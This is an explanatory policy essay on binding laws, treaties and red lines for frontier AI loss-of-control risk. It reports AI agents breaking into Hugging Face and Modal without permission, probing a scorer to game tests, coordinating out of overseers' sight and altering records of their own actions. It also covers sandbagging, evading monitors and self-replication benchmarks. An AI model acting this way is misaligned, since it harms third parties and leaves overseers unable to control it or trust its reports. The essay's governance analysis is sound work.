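# Governments as enforcers of AI safety: binding law, treaties and who should build frontier AI

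## What is being proposed, and what does a reader need to know first?

Proposals for binding limits on frontier AI would use the force of law to stop developers from taking steps that could leave people unable to control the systems they build. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and its maker is a frontier developer. These companies now decide largely for themselves how capable the next model should be and when to release it. Some researchers, campaigners and politicians want governments to take part of that decision away from them. The proposal consists of three claims:

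1. National law should forbid some steps toward loss of control and punish developers who take them.
2. The ban must be international, because a system that escapes control in one country endangers people in every other.
3. The state should act as referee. It should write the rules, inspect and punish, and leave the building of frontier AI to others.

A person can accept one of these claims without accepting the others. Someone might want a national ban but think a treaty is hopeless, or want a ban, a treaty and a government laboratory. Several American free-market writers roughly oppose every ban and also don't want the state to build frontier AI.

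### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is a neural network, a mathematical structure that consists of billions or trillions of numbers called weights. Developers set the weights through training, which the physicist Anthony Aguirre describes in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). They give the network a task, score its performance numerically, adjust the weights slightly to improve the score, and repeat. For a language model, the early task is usually to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of documents. Later rounds reward the model for following instructions, solving problems or operating software. Developers don't write the resulting behavior in advance, as they would the instructions in a conventional program. Andrea Miotti, founder of the non-profit ControlAI, writes in the online magazine Persuasion that engineers essentially grow these systems,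 and that the systems' inner workings are opaque even to them.

Training frontier AI models takes computing on an industrial scale. The usual measure is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Haydn Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, put OpenAI's GPT-2 at about 2 × 10²¹ operations and its GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵, a ten-thousandfold increase. He thought another increase of that size was possible by 2030. It would need tens of millions of advanced chips and five gigawatts of power, about the demand of a city of a million people. When he wrote, the most capable systems took months to train, and only a few companies could attempt such training, once or twice a year.

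Those figures matter politically because they mean a regulator would have something large to look for and few firms to watch. Belfield acknowledges that this assumes more compute and data will keep improving performance. If algorithms improve enough, or if developers learn to spread training over many sites, a dangerous model could be built somewhere much harder to spot. Miotti concedes this too, and sees it as a reason to act urgently because he thinks monitoring could become impossible within a few years.

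Developers often learn what a model can do only after they have trained it, and sometimes only after release. A rule that applies only after a dangerous ability is discovered may therefore come too late. Lawmakers have responded with compute thresholds, which require developers to give the government reports, test results or a risk assessment if they train a model with more than a set amount of compute. In 2024, Belfield named 10²⁶ operations as the emerging standard. Training compute works as a proxy for danger only as long as the two rise together.

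Testing starts during training and continues after it. The developer checks what the model does well and whether it could help someone build a weapon or break into computer systems. Outside testers, including government AI safety institutes, may also examine it. The developer may then train the model further or add safeguards before deciding whether to release it. Many companies let customers use a model over the internet but keep the weights on their own machines. Others publish the weights. Anyone with enough hardware can then run and alter the model, and nobody can recall it. Someone who steals a copy of the weights can do much the same.

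A developer can use a model internally well before releasing it to the public, so a government that checks models only at release will miss anything that goes wrong earlier. Belfield and Aguirre both want scrutiny to begin before training starts.

Commercial companies build nearly all of these models. In mid-November 2026, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz listed some of the newest releases in *AI #195*. They included Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Google's Hydrogen and Neon, and Qwen4 Max from the Chinese company Alibaba. Aguirre also names xAI and Meta among the companies that openly aim to build AI at or above human level. Belfield estimated that international rules could focus on five to ten firms.

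### What loss of control means

Loss of control is a situation in which an AI system acts against its operators' intent and people cannot reliably correct or stop it. A chatbot that gives wrong medical advice is not an example, because its maker can withdraw it. Nor is a model that a criminal uses to write malicious software, because the model does what the criminal asked. Either case may still call for a law of its own.

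Humans could lose control of very advanced AI in two ways. Aguirre writes that "we will grant power to it, or it will take it." If a company or an army hands more and more decisions to AI systems because they decide faster, it keeps control only as long as it can take those decisions back. People inside the organization may find it hard to tell when they no longer can.

Aguirre locates the danger in a combination of three properties: autonomy, or independence of action; generality, or breadth of competence; and intelligence, by which he means skill at mental tasks. A chess program has superhuman skill in one narrow field and threatens nobody. A system with all three properties at or above the top human level is what he calls artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Superintelligence lies further on and means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. (Since September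 2026 the US administration has used "super intelligence" for AI in general, so an American official who uses the phrase may mean nothing more than the products already on sale.)

Miotti argues that such systems would escape control because people cannot control what they can neither understand nor predict. Training, he says, produces a system that pursues goals, but nobody can read from the weights how it will pursue them. He also argues that a superhuman system would have every incentive to improve itself further and could far outstrip people in speed and sophistication. Meanwhile, he says, capabilities are growing much faster than research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people want. He cites an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that researchers understand perhaps three percent of what happens inside a model.

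Aguirre's conclusion goes further than his argument supports. Not knowing how a system works internally is a good reason to doubt that people could control it, but he concludes that it would be "inherently uncontrollable." A legal ban may not need that stronger conclusion, because a legislature can prohibit something risky without proving that it would certainly cause harm. The risk does have to be real, though, and some officials doubt that it is. In a September 2026 interview reported by BOL News, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, criticized talk of human extinction as extreme.

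### What makes a limit binding

A voluntary commitment is a promise without legal force. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported at the end of November 2026 that OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, want AI labs to agree on such limits, with safeguards in place before each step up. The labs could agree to the same limits a statute would set, but a company that broke the agreement would face embarrassment and no legal penalty, and one that never joined would face no consequences. Governments use voluntary arrangements too. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order "asking — not requiring" companies, as Fortune (2026) put it, to submit advanced models for a 30-day government review before release.

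Hard law means legally binding rules, in statutes or treaties, that are backed by penalties. These rules vary in strictness. A red line is a limit that a developer may not cross whatever the expected benefit, such as Miotti's ban on superintelligence. Licensing forbids an activity until a regulator approves it. Belfield's scheme begins with advance notice of large training runs and could grow into licensing, with regulators approving each run as they already approve rocket launches. To win approval, a developer might have to submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Aguirre combines several instruments, including hard caps on compute, which work as a red line, and strict liability for the most dangerous systems. Strict liability makes a developer pay for harm even if the developer was not careless.

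Official pressure falls between voluntary promises and binding law. The Pentagon's Emil Michael opposes new rules before release, but he has vowed to use export controls and other executive tools against AI companies that do not cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*. A company that gives in to such a threat complies voluntarily only in name. It also has less certainty than it would under a statute, because the official can change the terms.

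### How a treaty reaches a company

A treaty is an agreement between states that binds only those that consent to it. Negotiators settle a text, governments sign it, and each state then ratifies it under its own constitution. In the United States, the president needs the consent of two thirds of the senators present. Jeremie Harris, co-founder of Gladstone AI, called a treaty on AI "a non-starter" for that reason in his interview with Shapira, *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*. An ordinary statute can pass with fewer votes. Overcoming a filibuster takes 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, as Wiblin explains in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, although a presidential veto raises the requirement to 67 votes there and 290 in the House of Representatives.

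A treaty binds the states that ratify it. An AI company is not a party, so in practice the treaty affects it through the law of the country where it operates. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, requires each member state to make the forbidden acts crimes for people and companies on its territory. Congress passed the American statute to do this in 1998, a year after the United States joined.

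Miotti's plan for superintelligence would also have each member state stop anyone within its borders from developing it. The members would respond to attempts elsewhere with export controls, sanctions or intelligence cooperation. An international ban therefore depends on national ones, but a country could adopt a national ban without a treaty.

### Who holds which claims

Some people who oppose any ban on AI development also think governments should regulate AI rather than build it. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer rejects both outright government ownership of AI companies and the milder option of taking shares or a cut of the profits. He prefers broad taxes or regulation that applies to everyone, and he counts global bans on development among the "extreme" ideas of recent years.

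The journalist Spencer Ackerman called for public seizure of the AI companies in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026). In a follow-up, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), he said the owners should get nothing and proposed using the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute that gives the president powers over private industry. His case does not depend on believing the warnings about extinction. He writes that outsiders can only wonder whether the labs are building an extinction machine or committing fraud.

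| Who | Forbid some steps by law? | Make the ban international? | Keep the state from building? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti, in Persuasion | Yes: prohibit superintelligence | Yes: each member state prevents it at home | Nobody may build superintelligence; no stated view on lesser systems |
| Aguirre | Yes: compute caps, strict liability, tiered rules | Yes, in time; national measures can start at once | In part: nobody builds AGI, but public and non-profit bodies may develop controllable tools |
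| Belfield | In part: regulators could refuse a training run or a release | Yes: an international agency and an agreement on chips | No: the US and its allies build with companies in a joint project |
| Ackerman | Proposes seizure of the companies | Proposes a US measure | No: nationalization without compensation |
| Thierer, for the R Street Institute | No: generally applicable rules | No: calls global bans extreme | Yes, and no public shareholdings |
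| Michael, in BOL News | No: enforce existing law when problems occur | No view reported | Yes: no state ownership, whole or partial |

None of the six clearly holds all three claims. Miotti comes closest, and he renewed his call for a ban on superintelligence in September 2026 in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*. His ban would cover everyone, including governments, so he doesn't need a separate rule against governments building superintelligence. He leaves open whether governments should be allowed to build the powerful systems that his ban would still permit.

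Belfield's row shows that one plan can combine strict regulation with public development of AI. He argues that an allied project could be safer and more legitimate than a race among large companies or rival national programs. Within the industry, Altman has said that it might be better if building AGI were a government project, though he thought this unlikely on the current course, according to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*.

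The roles of referee and builder also overlap more than the table suggests. In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) argues that nationalization usually begins with equity stakes, subsidies, government purchasing and control over computing power, and that by this measure it has already begun. His examples include reported talks about a 5 percent federal stake in OpenAI and reports that India may take a share in Sarvam AI, which has had public support. In a statement for the R Street Institute, Thierer opposed the OpenAI stake, arguing that it would politicize the industry and encourage companies to court officials.

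Government stakes in AI developers also matter to people who want the state to enforce rules on frontier AI rather than build it. A government with a small, non-voting stake isn't building AI, but it gains when the company grows, and it may also be the authority that has to order the company to stop a training run.

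## Can a loss-of-control red line be written precisely enough to enforce?

Scientists and campaigners have already proposed specific red lines for AI. In March 2024, senior researchers from China, the United States and other countries met in Beijing as the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five things that no AI system should do or be able to do:

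- copy or improve itself, or create new systems at least as able, unless people explicitly approve and help
- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence
- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the treaties on biological and chemical weapons
- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other four lines

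In September 2025 two civil-society groups, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) at the United Nations. More than 300 prominent people have signed it. The call urges governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines" but doesn't specify any. The organizers give examples in a separate FAQ, but say the campaign endorses none of them. Some restrict what people may do with AI, such as giving it authority to launch nuclear weapons, while others restrict the systems themselves. One would prohibit systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorization. Another, the "termination principle," would prohibit developing systems that people cannot shut down immediately if they lose meaningful control.

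The proposals that bear most directly on loss of control concern self-replication, unauthorized self-improvement and systems that nobody can switch off. Self-improvement is hard to define because developers already use AI to build AI. Some of the 76 experts who discussed red lines in London in December 2025 said this made any threshold look arbitrary, according to The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*. Banning only unauthorized self-improvement doesn't solve the problem, since a manager could approve months of automated research with one signature.

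Read literally, the termination principle would ban publishing the weights of any powerful model, because a developer cannot switch off copies on other people's computers. Some supporters may want that result, but a legislature would have to choose it openly.

Self-replication is the easiest of these to define. It involves "identifiable actions and outcomes," according to *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website. If lawmakers cannot write a workable rule against self-replication, they will probably struggle with the others.

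### What a good line needs

In the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and eight colleagues name three properties that make a red line effective and enforceable. The first is clarity, which means that the forbidden behavior is well defined and measurable. The second is obvious unacceptability, which means that crossing the line would do severe harm and plainly offend social norms. The third is universality, which means that the line applies in the same way across contexts, countries and times.

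Russell and his colleagues admit that some of their own example red lines fall short of the criteria. Whether an answer counts as advice on weapons of mass destruction depends on what the user already knows and intends. A red line against discrimination would not be universal, because countries protect different groups.

Lawmakers can make a red line clearer by defining both conduct that is definitely acceptable and conduct that is definitely not, as *AI governance through global red lines* recommends. They can then use specific cases to shrink the gray area between the two. For self-replication, it would be acceptable for an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) to start a second copy of itself with a tool its operator supplied. Developers build systems that delegate work this way. It would be unacceptable for an agent to copy its weights to a rented server its operator knows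 nothing about. An agent that starts extra copies on its operator's own machines without asking falls in between, and lawmakers would have to decide whether to allow it.

Power-seeking has a much wider gray area. The same article suggests defining it as an action that gives a system a substantially greater capability to achieve goals in the future. An agent that installs a useful program could meet that definition.

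Universality may be the hardest property of a red line to keep. Participants in London expected governments and developers to claim national security exemptions. Exempting armed forces and intelligence agencies would leave out some of the organizations most likely to want powerful autonomous systems.

### Four ways to draft a ban on self-replication

A legislature can base the same rule on the harm a system does, its behavior, its measured capability, or the inputs that go into it. The wordings below are illustrations.

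| Draft | Rule on self-replication | What a prosecutor must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | A developer commits an offense if its system copies itself without authorization and the copies cause serious loss | The copying, the size of the loss, and that the copies caused it |
| Behavior | A developer commits an offense if its system copies itself to another computer without authorization | That the system made the copy and nobody authorized it |
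| Capability | Nobody may deploy or keep training a model that scores above a set mark on a self-replication test | The score, and that the test measures what it should |
| Inputs | Nobody may give a frontier model access to its own weights, or to accounts that can rent computers | What access the developer gave the model |

A red line can be defined by the harm a system causes. The IDAIS line on cyberattacks, for example, applies only when an attack causes serious loss. Courts know how to measure damage, and developers whose systems hurt nobody face no penalty. But a runaway system's copy can sit unnoticed on a rented server for six months without breaking the rule, even though this is exactly what the red line is supposed to prevent. By the time losses appear, it may be impossible to find all the copies. A harm-based rule may also punish a careful company for a freak accident and spare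 a careless one whose runaway system happened to break nothing expensive.

A red line can ban a behavior, as Russell and his colleagues do for self-replication: AI systems "must not autonomously create copies of themselves." The prosecutor doesn't need to show damage, but does have to show who or what made the copy, because a user might have told the system to back itself up, or a thief might have taken the weights. Most serious crimes also require proof of the defendant's state of mind, so the prosecutor may have to show that the developer knew of the danger or recklessly ignored it.

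A red line that bans the act of unauthorized self-copying misses any system that could copy itself but hasn't yet tried, and any copying that nobody detects. It could wrongly apply to a developer whose published model somebody else altered. It could also apply to researchers who ask a model to copy itself inside a sealed test, unless the law clearly states that their instructions count as authorization.

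The Global Call's example prohibits systems "capable of" replicating themselves, so a government could act before a system escaped. It would need a test for that capability, such as RepliBench, a benchmark from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). RepliBench has 20 evaluations that break self-replication into smaller tasks. A model must obtain weights and computing power, copy itself onto the new computers, and keep its access to them. The tasks include buying computing power from a cloud provider and passing the identity checks that financial services require.

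AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks 11 of the 20 evaluations over time. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, but by summer 2025 two frontier models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time. They did best at obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install themselves on the new computers and stay there. These figures are more than a year old, so they are weak evidence of what the models of late 2026 can do.

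A legal limit of 50 percent would have outlawed at least two leading models in 2025, when AISI thought models were unlikely to replicate successfully in real conditions. AISI also cautions that even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model could replicate itself in the real world or would try to. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, the institute had "not yet" seen evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate.

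An average score also differs from the chance of an escape, because a real escape requires success at every stage in sequence. If a model had a 60 percent chance at each of four stages, and the chances were independent, it would complete all four about 13 percent of the time (0.6⁴). But companies run many copies of a model at once, and with ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be about 75 percent. Real attempts aren't independent, because a failure may alert defenders, but a legislature still can't simply pick a round number and assume that models scoring below it are safe.

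A red line defined by capabilities will also cover useful products. Customers want a programming assistant that can rent a server and install software on it, but these skills are also steps toward self-replication.

**Input rules**, such as compute thresholds, restrict what developers put into a system or what kind of work they do on it. The experts in London discussed keeping advanced models away from the hardware that hosts them and from large financial or cloud services. They also discussed banning models that update their own weights in real time.

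An input rule would be the easiest for a prosecutor to use. The evidence consists of access settings, training logs and electricity bills, and the prosecutor doesn't have to prove what the model could do or why it did it. But the rule restricts only a proxy for the danger. As participants in London pointed out, a capable model might get around a ban on access by persuading a person to rent the server for it. Input rules can also prohibit harmless work. Spam filters and recommendation systems often learn continuously, so a broad ban on real-time weight updates would cover them. A ban on all research into self-replication would stop AISI from running its tests.

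### The Hugging Face break-in

A breach at Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets, shows how much the choice of draft matters. On July 16, 2026, the company disclosed that an autonomous AI system had broken into its internal network and reached some datasets and credentials. The company's AI-assisted monitoring had detected the intrusion. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026) reported that the company had analyzed more than 17,000 recorded events but still didn't know which model was responsible.

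Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the intruders were its own models. It had been testing how well they could hack, with some of their usual safeguards turned down, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The company published a fuller account on August 26. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from an internal research model. The main dates were these:

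- **May 12:** During training, an agent left a note for other agents on an internal server.
- **May 26:** An agent reached the internet without permission. An OpenAI team noticed disallowed internet access and agents' use of the message board in late May.
- **June 26:** Agents gained administrator rights on the internal server.
- **July 5:** OpenAI opened a security investigation after an outage. The leaders in charge didn't know about the message board, and hacking tests later resumed.
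- **July 9:** An agent took control of part of a customer's application at Modal, a cloud company.
- **July 11–12:** Agents broke into Hugging Face.
- **July 13–19:** Agents broke further into OpenAI's own research network.
- **July 19–20:** An OpenAI alarm went off, and investigators connected the activity to Hugging Face.

METR and Redwood Research, two outside organizations that study AI risks, examined part of the episode. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI first described the attack as an attempt to steal the test answers, but METR concluded that the main aim seemed to be finding out how the automatic scorer worked. Nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to do either.

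#### Did the agents cross a line?

On the published evidence, the agents did not cross the line on self-replication. The main findings from OpenAI and METR include stolen credentials, copied data and control over other people's servers, but no agent that copied its own weights to another machine. Hugging Face did describe "self-migrating" control software that the attacker had placed on public services. This comes close, but a defense lawyer would argue that the software was a tool and that the model never copied itself. The self-replication line, the clearest of those proposed, would therefore probably not have covered an incident that OpenAI called unprecedented.

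The termination principle would have done little better. OpenAI could stop the test runs, and it began doing so on July 19, but by then the agents had been inside other companies' systems for more than a week. A developer has to know about a problem before it can respond with a shutdown, so a shutdown rule would also need a duty to monitor. OpenAI has since adopted something similar for its most severe alerts, and expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

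A ban on breaking into computers fits the facts better, and the four drafts give different answers.

If a red line is defined by harm, as the IDAIS line is, the offense could hardly have occurred before July 11. Hugging Face had to rebuild machines and replace credentials, and the agents obtained a limited amount of private data. A prosecutor would still have to persuade a court that this amounted to serious financial loss or equivalent harm, and OpenAI's summary gives no figure for the loss.

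The agents clearly violated a red line defined by behavior. Russell and his colleagues list unauthorized access to computer systems among their examples, and the agents had gained such access at Modal by July 9. If the rule also protects a developer's own systems, the violation began on June 26 at the latest. A court can't punish the agents, so OpenAI would be the defendant. Under strict liability, the facts above would probably be enough to hold it liable.

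If the law required proof of recklessness, both sides would have a case. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI also had software that monitors a model's written reasoning, but did not run it on these tests. The company has concluded that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI could respond that it had checked the test environment beforehand, that the agents used previously unknown flaws, and that the people running the July response didn't know what colleagues had seen in May.

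The prosecutor would need OpenAI's records to settle any of this. METR's investigators worked at OpenAI's offices by invitation, for six days in total. OpenAI set the dates they could examine, and they couldn't verify the company's report. In about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated, the investigators found that agents had altered the record of their own actions, though only on a small scale. METR has since called for fuller investigations to establish which models took part, what safeguards were active and what caused the behavior. It thinks this could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

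This case complicates a capability draft, because OpenAI's test of how dangerous its models were led to the break-in. A law that requires developers to test for dangerous abilities must therefore also regulate how they test. It must also apply before release, since OpenAI says it never intended to release its research model. The Global Call's example on cyberattacks prohibits the "uncontrolled release" of dangerous hacking agents, so it would probably not have covered that model.

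Input rules could have applied earliest, since the government could have demanded a safety plan before training began. OpenAI describes the research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, another model in the test, so a compute threshold low enough to cover Sol would probably have covered the research model too. A rule against running hacking tests without monitoring the models' reasoning would have been even easier to enforce, since OpenAI has said publicly that its monitors weren't running. OpenAI would have broken that rule with the first such test, before anyone outside the company was harmed.

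That result depends heavily on hindsight. A lawmaker in 2025 might have required isolation from the internet instead, and OpenAI could have argued that it had complied. OpenAI now requires monitoring for training and tests in which models at or above Sol's level use tools. Regulators could copy that practice into law, but the rule would come after the accident.

### Can a model cheat the test?

A red line based on capability works only if tests reveal what a model can do. AISI reports that models can sometimes distinguish tests from ordinary use. They can also underperform on purpose, which is called sandbagging. When researchers instructed models to hide a dangerous skill, some did so without losing performance on harmless tasks, and some did so subtly enough to fool automated monitors. Software that examines a model's internal activity detected sandbagging well in a small model, but accuracy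 fell when AISI tried its methods on a larger model with a more complicated task.

AISI had not caught a model sandbagging on its own initiative during a test, so this is still only a possibility. But even without sandbagging, a low score can understate what a model can do. When AISI gave a leading model better tools and instructions, the model's score on a set of hacking tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. A developer has little reason to provide those improvements if too high a score would mean losing its product.

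The agents in July tried to cheat in the opposite direction, by studying the scoring system so they would pass. A regulator could therefore see a score that is too high for one model and too low for another.

IDAIS tries to solve the problem by making deception a separate red line. This gives a government grounds to act if it catches a model misleading its testers. But the red line doesn't help if the model deceives them successfully, because the regulator would need a reliable test for deception, and the lack of reliable tests is the original problem.

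A better reply is to treat high and low scores differently. A high score that testers have checked for cheating shows that a model has the skill, while a low score shows only that the testers didn't find it. The law can therefore put the burden of proof on developers, as IDAIS proposes, so that a low score alone is never enough for permission to proceed. In practice, developers would need a license based on a safety case, and it would be a crime to train or deploy a model without approval. Prosecutors would then have to prove only that a developer acted without approval, and could leave the disputed science to the regulator.

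Developers may have no adequate safety case to submit. *AI governance through global red lines* acknowledges that makers of current language models "probably" cannot show that their systems will stay within a red line. Supporters of this approach would still require proof, pointing out that a nuclear operator must prove its plant safe before switching it on, even if it doesn't yet know how to build one that safe. But a ban on self-replicating AI enforced to that standard could halt most new frontier models, including many that would never have copied themselves. A legislature that wants a narrower ban would have to accept weaker evidence, such as good test results combined with constant monitoring, and some risk that a dangerous model gets through.

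## Why not leave the limits to developers, courts and markets?

A frontier developer can adopt any red line as company policy without waiting for a legislature. Customers can refuse to buy from a reckless company, and courts can make it pay for damage it causes. Anyone who wants binding limits has to explain why these pressures aren't enough. The usual argument has three premises:

1. A developer bears only part of the harm it risks.
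2. A company that stops alone loses ground to its rivals.
3. Nobody can compensate the victims of an irreversible harm afterwards.

### How the argument works

Suppose a company worth $1 trillion can release a powerful model now or spend six months making it safer. Releasing it now carries a 1 percent chance of an accident that does $10 trillion of damage, so the expected damage is $100 billion. But the company can't lose more than the $1 trillion it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $10 billion. If an early release would bring in an extra $20 billion, the company comes out ahead on average by releasing now, even though the expected damage is five times what it gains.

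The figures are invented, but real companies have the same mismatch between what they are worth and the harm they could cause. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in its leaked share prospectus, laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and also warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." No company is worth enough to cover harm on that scale.

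Now add a rival of the same size with the same choice. Suppose a company that releases while the other waits takes $20 billion of business from it, and neither gains business if both release or both wait. The company's expected results are then:

| | Rival waits | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| Company waits | 0 | Loses $20 billion |
| Company releases | Gains $10 billion | Loses $10 billion |

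Whatever the rival does, the company is $10 billion better off releasing than waiting. The rival reasons the same way, so both release, and each ends up $10 billion worse off than if both had waited.

The result depends on the business at stake ($20 billion) being larger than the company's own expected loss ($10 billion). If customers and staff punished haste enough to bring the business at stake below $10 billion, both companies would wait. Courts can't deter the companies further, because the example already assumes that an accident costs the company everything. A government could make waiting the better choice for both companies by adding an expected penalty above $10 billion. If inspectors caught only half of all violations, the fine would have to exceed $20 billion.

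Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calls this dynamic a race to the bottom. Karpf (2026), one of his critics, agrees on this point. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* says that a handful of unrestrained companies racing for customers and investors is a recipe for the worst outcomes, and adds that Amodei's own company is winning.

Amodei thinks companies can also compete to be careful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says he asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he reports, those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice. If he is right, a hasty company gains less than the example assumes. But he acknowledges that Anthropic has the most influence when it leads, and that by staying ahead it speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second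 Pacing the Frontier Essay*, concludes that rivals copy the speed along with the safety practices, and he considers those practices badly inadequate anyway.

A court can order a company to pay for stolen data or a damaged network, but compensation would be useless after irreversible harm, such as an accident that kills the claimants or leaves people without control of the institutions that would enforce the judgment. Engineers made aviation safer by learning from mistakes, and they would lose that chance too.

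Even if all three premises hold, they show only that developers left alone would take too much risk. A regulator could still choose the wrong limits, or choose the right ones too late. The case for binding rules therefore also needs some reason to trust the regulator.

### Promises without penalties

In 2023 the Biden White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, including outside testing, protection of model weights and labels for AI-generated content. Sixteen companies had signed by July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched the companies' own publications for evidence up to the end of 2024. A company earned a point only if its documents showed it had done what the indicator described.

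The average score was 53 percent, with OpenAI highest at 83 percent and Apple lowest at 13 percent. The average for protecting model weights was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. But OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, the developers that matter most for loss of control, all scored at least 60 percent overall.

The study shows that outsiders often couldn't tell whether a company had kept its promises, and the White House had set up no monitoring. That matters for the competition argument too, because a company that can't check whether its rivals are holding back has less reason to hold back itself. A company with a low score may still have kept its word, since the companies had mostly not promised to publish what they did and have good reasons to keep some security measures secret. Even a high score doesn't prove that the promise changed anything, because the company might have done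 the same work without it.

None of the eight commitments required anyone to stop building, so the scores are weak evidence of how companies behave when keeping a promise would hurt their business. Anthropic had pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety rulebook, to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy and dropped the pledge. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

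The new condition depends on what competitors do, which makes it some of the most direct evidence for the premise that competition keeps a company from stopping alone. The company may still have acted in good faith, since a company that believes its rivals are less careful may reasonably think that pausing would make the world more dangerous. Either way, the pledge protected the public only until the company changed its mind.

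Other companies may do the same with less publicity. Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of the diplomatic forum AI Safety Connect, writes in The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* that nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set thresholds at which a model requires extra caution. He says, without giving examples, that they "move the goalposts" as the race intensifies.

Companies' promises can also expire. In 2024 leading AI companies signed the AI Elections Accord, a pledge to limit the risks of AI to elections, and many published progress reports. The pledge expired at the end of that year. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) reports that the 2025 Munich Security Conference featured no effort to replace it.

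### The White House Accord

President Trump has revived the voluntary approach. On September 29, 2026, he and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new name for AI in general. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists four layers of control that each company should establish:

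- internal controls that monitor what models can do and keep them from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an external auditor or evaluator that checks them as well
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes problems

Trump called the accord "morally binding," but it creates no legal duties. Amodei called it "a start," while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility, as Basu reported.

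The external auditor is an improvement on 2023, when nobody had the job of checking. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord doesn't establish a common auditor or a single testing method, and the companies will develop the standards together. None of the four layers sets a level of danger at which a company must stop training. Alibaba and the other Chinese developers haven't signed, so the accord does nothing about competition from them.

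After a meeting on December 3, the White House announced that the companies that signed the AI accord had agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027. They will also "aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Nobody can yet score the accord as Wang and colleagues scored its predecessor.

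### What the 2026 pauses show

Companies sometimes pause work despite competition, as several leading ones did in 2026. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI suspended for two weeks some of the training that prepares its latest models for release, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company delayed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, or training by reward, until August 28. Anthropic, whose models had also entered outside systems during tests, halted external hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

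In late September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again. An agent had bypassed internet restrictions during a training run and queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Days later, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests.

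These decisions were probably expensive. OpenAI gave up the release of a new flagship model while it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from investors. The decisions weaken any claim that a frontier developer will stop only if the law compels it. The GPT-6.1 decision is especially strong evidence, because the company's own tests found the fault before the model was released.

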